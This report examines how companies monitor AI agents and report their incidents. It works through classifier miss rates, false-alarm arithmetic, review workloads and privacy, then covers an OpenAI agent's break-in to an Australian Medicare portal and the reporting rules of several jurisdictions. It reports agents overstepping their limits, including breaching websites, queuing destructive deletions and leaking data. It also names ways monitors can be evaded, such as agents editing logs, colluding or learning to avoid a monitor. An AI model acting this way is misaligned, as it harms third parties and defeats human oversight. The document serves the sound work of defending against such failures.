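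Anthropic tested this two-check system on 10,000 agent actions from its own staff's use. The first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second check raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

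BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with a much worse result. Researchers wrote tasks in which things the agent was allowed to touch were close to things it wasn't. Auto mode stopped only 27 of the 142 actions the agent wasn't allowed to take, a miss rate of 81%. Some never reached the classifier because auto mode doesn't check certain kinds of action. Among the kinds it does check, it missed 70%. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so these figures don't describe ordinary use, but vague requests such as "tidy up the shared folder" are common in offices.

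The classifier has changed since those tests. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks built by Apollo Research had fallen from 12% to 7% after improvements.

Monitoring an agent's whole trajectory also shows the order of its actions. In one case OpenAI disclosed, an agent tasked with summarising public data on medical spending tried another route into the Australian Medicare website after the site denied it access by the first. Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that the system should have treated this sequence as a red flag. If a monitor checked each request separately, both might look like ordinary attempts to open a page.

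Long tasks often pass through several agents, and a helper agent treats the main agent's instructions as the user's. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when an agent hands over work and again when the results come back. A monitor can also read a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, so a harmless-looking explanation is weak evidence that an action is safe.

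### Looking at everyone at once

Some problems are visible only when records from many sessions are examined together. Chan and colleagues suggest, for example, that a monitor could look for sellers' agents whose prices move together, a possible sign of collusion. Arora names coordination between agents as one of four things that current monitors tend to miss. The others are slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, agents that edit their own logs, and the use of permitted tools for unintended purposes.

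Reading everyone's conversations would be a serious invasion of privacy. Anthropic designed its tool Clio to avoid this by giving analysts aggregate findings about how people use its models. Clio's developers, quoted by Rao and colleagues, acknowledge that the tool can't establish for certain what a user intended, that its findings may not apply to other AI systems, and that stronger privacy protection leaves analysts with less detail.

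For the office agent, a similar tool might show only groups of at least 1,000 sessions. If a faulty update made the agent send 5,000 invoices twice in one morning, the affected sessions would stand out as a group. The ten daily leaks would stay hidden, because ten sessions are too few to form a group. If the company lowered the minimum to five sessions, it might see the leaks, but its staff could also recognise a small clinic from the group's description.

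Later work, such as Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, has used combined data to study agents as well as chatbots. In another analysis, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each of a set of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those in auto mode.

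That comparison requires data from many sessions. It is limited because the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work than other users do.

### Nine leaks among 1,000 false alarms

If the office agent leaks one file per 100,000 sessions, it leaks ten files a day across its million daily sessions. A monitor that catches 90% of leaks finds nine of them. If the monitor also raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other 999,990 sessions, the company gets about 1,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

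The false alarms outnumber the leaks because harmless sessions are much more common. For half its alarms to be real, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0009%, or nine in a million.

Good results on a common failure therefore don't carry over to a rare one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a simple detector for agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. When set to flag a tenth of the trajectories on a benchmark, the detector caught 72% of these failures, and half its alarms were correct. An AI model used as a judge caught only 13% with the same number of alarms. The detector's figures imply that about 7% of the trajectories contained the failure. At the same hit and false-alarm rates, a detector of leaked files would catch seven of the ten leaks a day and raise about 54,000 false alarms.

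In Anthropic's tests, a second check of what the first check had flagged removed about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the dangerous actions the first check had caught. If a second check did as well for the office agent, the sessions still flagged would be eight leaks and 47 false alarms.

Another approach is to monitor only the riskier sessions. Suppose the agent sends something outside the firm in 20% of sessions, and nine of the ten leaks occur in those sessions. The tenth might go out in a calendar invitation, which the rule doesn't count as external. The table compares the options, assuming ten minutes of human review per alarm.

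| Monitoring | Leaks found a day | False alarms a day | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on every session | 9 | 1,000 | 168 |
| Two checks on every session | 8 | 47 | 9 |
| One check on the riskier 20% | 8 | 200 | 35 |
| Two checks on the riskier 20% | 7 | 9 | 3 |

In the last row, monitoring misses two more leaks a day but takes 165 fewer hours of work. That trade-off is worthwhile if the other seven leaks would otherwise be overlooked among 1,000 false alarms, but not if each leak could ruin a customer.

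The company should still monitor a random sample of the other 80%, in case its idea of risk is wrong. A 1% sample would cover 8,000 sessions a day and add only about eight false alarms. It would catch a leak about once every 111 days on average, so it would be a slow check on the rule and do little to stop leaks.

Checking in two steps can also save computing. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic cut the extra computing for another set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share that looked risky.

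### Finding out what the monitor missed

The company can't know that its monitor catches 90% of leaks unless it looks for the ones the monitor missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people judge the flagged cases to estimate false alarms and review a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate misses. The sample should include the kinds of session in which the monitor is likely to fail. If reviewers check one in 100 of these risky sessions and one in 1,000 of the others, each miss they find counts in the estimate as 100 misses for the first group and 1,000 for the second.

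Sampling works badly for very rare failures. If the monitor misses one leak a day among a million unflagged sessions, and people review 1,000 of those sessions at random each day, they will find a missed leak about once every 1,000 days.

The company could learn much faster by adding 100 invented leaks to copies of real sessions and counting how many the monitor flags. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends the same test for human reviewers, with known errors mixed into the cases they approve. Invented leaks only resemble failures that someone has already imagined, so the random sample is still useful.

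### Who reviews the alarms

Reviewing 1,009 alarms a day at ten minutes each would take 21 people working eight-hour days. With ten reviewers, the company could clear 480 a day, and about 3,700 alarms would be waiting by the end of a week. If one of those is a real leak, the outsider already has the file, even though the monitor flagged the leak correctly.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a limit on each reviewer's workload and tracking how long cases wait and how often reviewers catch planted errors. When the work exceeds the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. These steps cost money just when the product is most popular, so the company should agree on the limit before release.

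More reviews don't help much if the reviewers make mistakes. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many of an agent's cases must go to people for the agent and its reviewers together to reach a given reliability. When people handle 90% of their cases correctly, the average share across its scenarios is about 53%. When they handle 80% correctly, the average rises to 76%, and in 311 of the 496 scenarios, every case must go to a person. These figures come from assumed success rates, not measurements of real reviewers.

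Real reviewers may also perform worse as the number of alarms grows, as Anthropic's paid testers did. Computer security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in that field. Reviewers of an office agent would also need to know whether a contract was confidential, which a specialist in security alerts can't tell from the file name.

Users can't be relied on to monitor agents themselves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that the software developers it studied rarely watched their agents work and mostly reviewed the final result, perhaps because they gave the agents small, quick tasks. If an agent opens a personnel file to schedule a meeting, a user who checks only that the meeting is in the calendar won't find out.

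### Stopping the agent in time

The company has to hold a suspicious email until a reviewer has checked it, because a review takes ten minutes and sending takes a second. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises placing human checks where a person can still change the outcome. It also warns that the situation may change while a case waits. By the time a reviewer approves an email, the employee may have cancelled it or someone may have edited the attached contract, so the agent should check for such changes before sending.

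The company can't ask a person about every blocked action. Anthropic's false-alarm rate is 0.4% per action, so an office session with 50 checked actions would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. At a million sessions a day, that would mean 180,000 interrupted sessions. Anthropic instead tells the agent why the action was blocked and instructs it to find a safer way. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If nobody is available, the session ends.

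Automatic blocking can prevent large losses during internal use. Anthropic describes a long session in which its agent tried to stop programs in about 2,000 places at once and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. By contrast, Srikumar and Nguyen report that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

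The developer can pause the agent, the customer can withdraw its permissions, and the storage provider can disable a link. The storage provider can act fastest on the leaked contract, because pausing the agent doesn't close a link that already exists. The developer's night staff therefore need a contact at the storage provider and permission to pause the agent without asking the sales department first.

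METR described a simple monitor that pauses a test when an action looks harmful and sends the action to a human reviewer. As The Indian Express reports, METR also listed ways the monitor could fail. A harmful action might not match the monitor's criteria, the monitor might never see it or might fail to recognise it, or the reviewer might wrongly approve it.

### Privacy and business secrets

The more a company records of what its agent does, the more it learns about the agent's users. An employee might ask the office agent to book a cancer screening, draft a complaint about a manager or find a lawyer. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many human activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. A government or a company could then monitor people more easily through a few agent providers than directly. Removing names from the records may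 not be enough to protect users, since the time and details of an action can reveal who asked for it.

A customer has good reason to keep its contracts secret from the developer and from other customers, but companies may also call information confidential because it would embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits. One participant in the NIST workshops described incentives to hide "socially useful, but personally disfavorable information". Neither motive is a good reason to withhold the fact that an agent leaked a file, and the company can report the leak without revealing the file's contents.

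Chan and colleagues suggest limiting the number of records and how much detail people can see in them. Most staff might see only totals, investigators might see records without names, and seeing a named record might require a specific reason and outside approval. The office agent's developer could apply this by checking sessions as they run and storing only the type of action, the time, the agent's identifier and the result of the check. The customer would keep the full log on its own system for 90 days and let the developer see individual sessions after an alarm.

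Restrictions on agents can't replace monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen argue this against people who prefer restrictions, because restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted and monitoring is meant for the rest. But restrictions can reduce how much monitoring the company needs. If the office agent can't open salary files, nobody has to search its sessions for leaked salaries or store records that contain them.

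When customers keep the full logs, the developer can't search them for past incidents. Suppose it discovers in June that a certain phrase in an email has been making the agent forward attachments since April. It would have to ask 10,000 firms to search their own logs, and some will have switched logging off.

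## Reporting incidents and acting on them across borders

In August 2026, OpenAI discovered, also by searching old records, that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June. The website's owner had not noticed the break-in, and OpenAI took another month to tell the owner.

### The Medicare case

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance programme, Medicare, had a website where researchers could look up Medicare statistics. On 18 June, OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending and got past the blocks on this website after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It read parts of the website's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the government released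 on 23 November.

The incident happened during testing. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's statement that its models were looking up answers about Australia in an internal evaluation, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often customers' agents do such things. It is more useful for understanding reporting, because OpenAI had the agent's full record, and a customer's agent might have left OpenAI with a much less complete one.

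| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent got into the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI found the case while reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff saw the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the case | 93 |
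| 24 September | The government announced it | 98 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answered questions at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |
| 10 November | The government accepted 18 recommendations from a review | 145 |

(Some accounts give 19 June for the access, because it was already the next morning in Australia. The discovery date comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, while the released documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the case by 12 August.)

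Nobody who could repair the portal knew about the flaw for the first 54 days, and OpenAI then knew about it for 30 days before Services Australia did. At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said it had since learned that it is better to warn people even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

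The last five days of the delay occurred within the agency. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and a weekend followed. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it for 89 days after the agent did, though there is no public evidence that this happened. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had opened patient records.

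Late notice also puts evidence at risk. An agency that deletes its logs after 90 days would have lost its 18 June logs one day after taking the portal offline. The first public account was also incomplete. In September, Marles said that the agent's visits to three other Australian sites had been normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites.

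### What a useful report contains

Eurasia Review proposes a short, structured record that the people affected, researchers and authorities could all use. The table shows such a record, filled in with invented details, for the Polish firm whose office agent sends a false invoice to a shop in Morocco.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Assignment | Send this month's invoices to existing customers |
| Tools | Email, the customer list and an invoicing program |
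| Action taken | Sent a €400 invoice to a shop that had bought nothing |
| Boundary crossed | The instruction to bill existing customers only |
| Evidence | The instruction, tool calls and email, with times and the agent's identifier |
| Effect on others | The shop paid, and two more shops received similar invoices |
| Containment | The firm switched off invoicing at 14:10 and refunded the shop |
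| Conditions for resuming | A new check against orders, which must stop a replay of this session |

An incident report should separate what the agent did from theories about why. The email to the shop is a fact, but the claim that the agent invented a customer to meet a sales target is a guess, even if the agent offers that explanation. For a near miss, the report should also name the safeguard that worked, such as the maintainer's refusal in AISI's July tests.

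Different readers need different versions of an incident report. The shop needs to know within hours that the invoice is false, but doesn't need the rest of the record. Eurasia Review proposes sharing technical details of a break-in confidentially with the affected operator or a regulator, and publishing a summary of the scope, the consequences and the steps taken to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI's email to Services Australia described what the agent had done, listed what it had apparently not touched and offered supporting evidence. But the email presented the case as a security vulnerability, which may be why Services Australia handled it like any other vulnerability report and rated its impact as low. A clearer report would have opened by saying that an AI agent had already used the vulnerability.

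### The US practices of 16 October 2026

In the US, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have since published guidance for such cases, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, which covers today's agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order told federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence".

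The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures set by their operator. These measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the task or ensure human oversight. A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

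The US terms don't match the OECD's, which depend on harm. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests, which caused no known harm, were control incidents under the US definition but probably only hazards under the OECD's. A combined count of "incidents" from both kinds of record would therefore mix different types of event.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If the office agent forwards a contract on its own initiative, that may be a control incident, but forwarding it because of a prompt injection falls outside the definition. The customer sees a leaked contract either way and may need days to find the cause, so the company should warn the customer first and classify the event later.

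The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as particularly concerned about unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. That description fits the Medicare agent much better than a commercially available office agent.

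The ten practices fall into five stages. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the whole set, which includes these steps:

1. Prepare. Give agents only the access they need, state the limits of the task, and route any internet access through a monitored gateway. Hold drills, and open a channel through which outsiders can report an incident.
2. Detect. Keep monitors and logs where the agent can't interfere with them, and place decoys that reveal an agent outside its bounds.
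3. Respond. Stop the affected agents, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence, including actions that the controls rejected. Have people verify the key facts, and cross-check with models from a different family.
4. Recover. Rebuild from clean copies, test that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
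5. Report. Warn everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through. Meet legal duties, then share details voluntarily with NIST and the NSA, and with the public where appropriate.

The advice to use a different model family addresses a weakness in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in which METR had to rely on one of the two models involved to analyse the records. The guidance also warns that a careless correction during training could make future misbehaviour harder to detect. For instance, a company that penalises only the sessions its monitor catches may teach the model to avoid the monitor.

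All of this is voluntary, and the agencies have left a scale for scoring severity to future work. Lawyers writing in National Law Review nevertheless expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. The practices could then matter in contracts and lawsuits without becoming law.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. That seems too harsh on the reporting stage, where developers are expected to warn affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them. But the guidance is written for the organisation running the agent, so Services Australia would have found little in it about spotting somebody else's agent on its server.

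### What the law already requires

The European Union and two American states have binding rules. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with Article 55 of the AI Act.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
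| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | The same, including serious cybersecurity breaches | The same | 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents (Article 73), with monitoring after sale (Article 72) | The authority of the member state where the incident occurred | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
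| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Critical safety incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

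High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. An office agent that books meetings and sends invoices would usually not be high-risk. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026.

The Medicare breach would probably not have triggered any of the American reporting duties, even if the California and New York laws had both been in force. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is injured, but the Medicare agent got around Australia's controls, not its developer's. New York's final text largely follows California's.

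In the EU, an incident counts as serious only if it leads to serious harm to people, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, so near misses don't qualify. The code's category for cybersecurity breaches might cover a case like Medicare, if the breach counted as serious. The report would then go to the AI Office within five days, but the code wouldn't oblige the office to pass it to the Australian government.

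None of the rules in the table covers the false invoice, which came from an ordinary office agent and cost a shop €400. Even if the agent had been high-risk, Article 73 requires reports to go to the member state where the incident occurred, and Morocco isn't a member state. None of these rules requires the developer to warn the affected person or service directly. Other laws sometimes cover what these rules miss. European data protection law, for example, gives companies 72 hours to report most leaks of personal data to a regulator.

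Another approach is to require the victim to report. A 2022 US law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one occurred. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* notes that the rule that would put the law into effect was still under White House review on 11 November 2026. Such a requirement wouldn't have helped in the Medicare case, because the victim didn't know about the incident.

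Australia has promised to act, but less firmly than some headlines suggested. The review's third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no start date. The government also plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and dedicated legislation may follow in 2027.

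### International channels

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor covers the most countries. It automatically collects and classifies cases from news sources around the world, so it can record an incident only after journalists report it. In the Medicare case, that was 98 days after the access. Its entries are also preliminary. One of them, OECD's *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* (2026), labels its summary as AI-generated and states that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. The AI Incident Database, a separate collection, lists the Medicare case as incident 1707, with five reports attached. Both collections help researchers find patterns in public cases, but neither can warn a website's owner before an incident is in the news.

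In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, a form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. Countries that adopt it could compare cases more easily, but it does not require any company to fill in the form.

The network of government institutes that ran the nine-language tests described earlier has so far produced joint tests and guidance on measurement. It could in principle pass warnings between its members, which include Australia. But Australia's institute heard of the Medicare breach nine days after Services Australia received OpenAI's email. By then a minister's aide was already worried that people would ask when the institute had been told.

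The newest channel is between governments. Axios reported that the United States announced an AI incident channel with China on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. It also reported that the announcement included a wider dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither government has publicly described using the channel for an incident. It might one day help in a crisis, for example if one country mistook an agent's attack for a deliberate act by the other, but it doesn't help a shop owner who has received a false invoice.

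### Who can act on a report

A report is useful only to someone who can act on it, and each party can act on the false invoice in a different way. Besides pausing the agent, the developer can look for the same behaviour among its other customers and correct the model. The Polish firm can switch off invoicing and return the money. The company that hosts the agent can preserve records and cut off access if the firm doesn't respond. The shop can refuse to pay and warn its neighbours. A regulator can compel evidence and alert other firms, but it will usually be the slowest to stop a payment.

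The affected service should therefore be told first. OpenAI did write to the organisation that could close the flaw, and much of the remaining delay came from its choice of mailbox. A phone call to the agency's security centre, which worked around the clock, might have saved several days. The later delay in telling the prime minister's office did less damage, because the portal was already offline. Leaving out the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency, mattered more, because it was better placed than Services Australia to check whether other government sites had the same weakness. It learned of the case on 15 September.

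Reporting incidents across borders is harder at scale. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. A developer in that position needs a list of security contacts in many countries and staff who can follow up when nobody answers. With an open-weight model, there may be no developer with records to send, in which case the affected service has to start the investigation itself.

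### Whether reporting should be mandatory

The best argument for a legal duty to report incidents is that the developer may be the only party who knows about them. A developer that reports voluntarily also decides when it has enough facts to report, and it has reasons to wait. In September 2026, OpenAI publicly discussed its agents' use of a German wiki only after Reuters had reported it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* records that the company then said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing its own framework, and that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary one would be enough. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

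A duty would also make companies easier to compare. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. Its agents may have behaved better, or it may have searched less. Under a voluntary system, a company can look worse than others because it searched more thoroughly.

However, reporting deadlines alone would fix only part of the delay. If Australian law had required OpenAI to report within 15 days of discovery, the email would have arrived on 26 August, 15 days earlier than it did. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have arrived on 14 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. A duty to report therefore needs a duty to monitor, because a company that never searches its records would have nothing to report.

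It is fair to object that reporting takes too much work. Suppose the office agent's permission check blocks 1,000 attempts a day to send a file to the wrong person. If each attempt required a one-hour report, the company would need 125 people to write them. Small developers would give up, and regulators would never read the reports. It would make more sense to report every case that reached an outsider, the first near miss of each new kind, and monthly totals for the rest. Even a narrow rule takes time to draft. CISA proposed its rule for critical infrastructure in 2024, and many commenters asked for lighter burdens and clearer definitions.

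The case for secrecy is strongest while a flaw is still open and weakens quickly after that. On 18 September, three days after the Medicare portal went offline, a Services Australia official wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. His agency was still checking its logs, which is a good reason for a short silence. But governments also prefer to choose when bad news appears, and Australia has published the review's recommendations without its findings. Other countries can therefore adopt the recommendations but can't check them against the evidence.

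Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that Australia is expected to give those who report in time some protection from penalties. That seems sensible if the protection covers the reported incident but not a failure to prevent the next one.

Sovereignty is the hardest objection to answer. The US guidance invites companies to send details of incidents to the NSA, an intelligence agency. If an American company's agent breaks into a Kenyan bank, a full report could show the NSA how to get into that bank before anyone in Kenya has repaired the flaw. Kenya would have good reason to object, and the United States would object just as strongly if a Chinese developer sent Beijing details of an American hospital's security flaws.

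Splitting the record would answer much of this objection. The developer would describe the victim's weakness only to the victim and, if the victim's country requires it, to that country's authorities. It could share the rest more widely, including the agent's assignment, its tools, the boundary it crossed and how the company stopped it. Another developer could use that part to test its own agents without learning which bank had the flaw.
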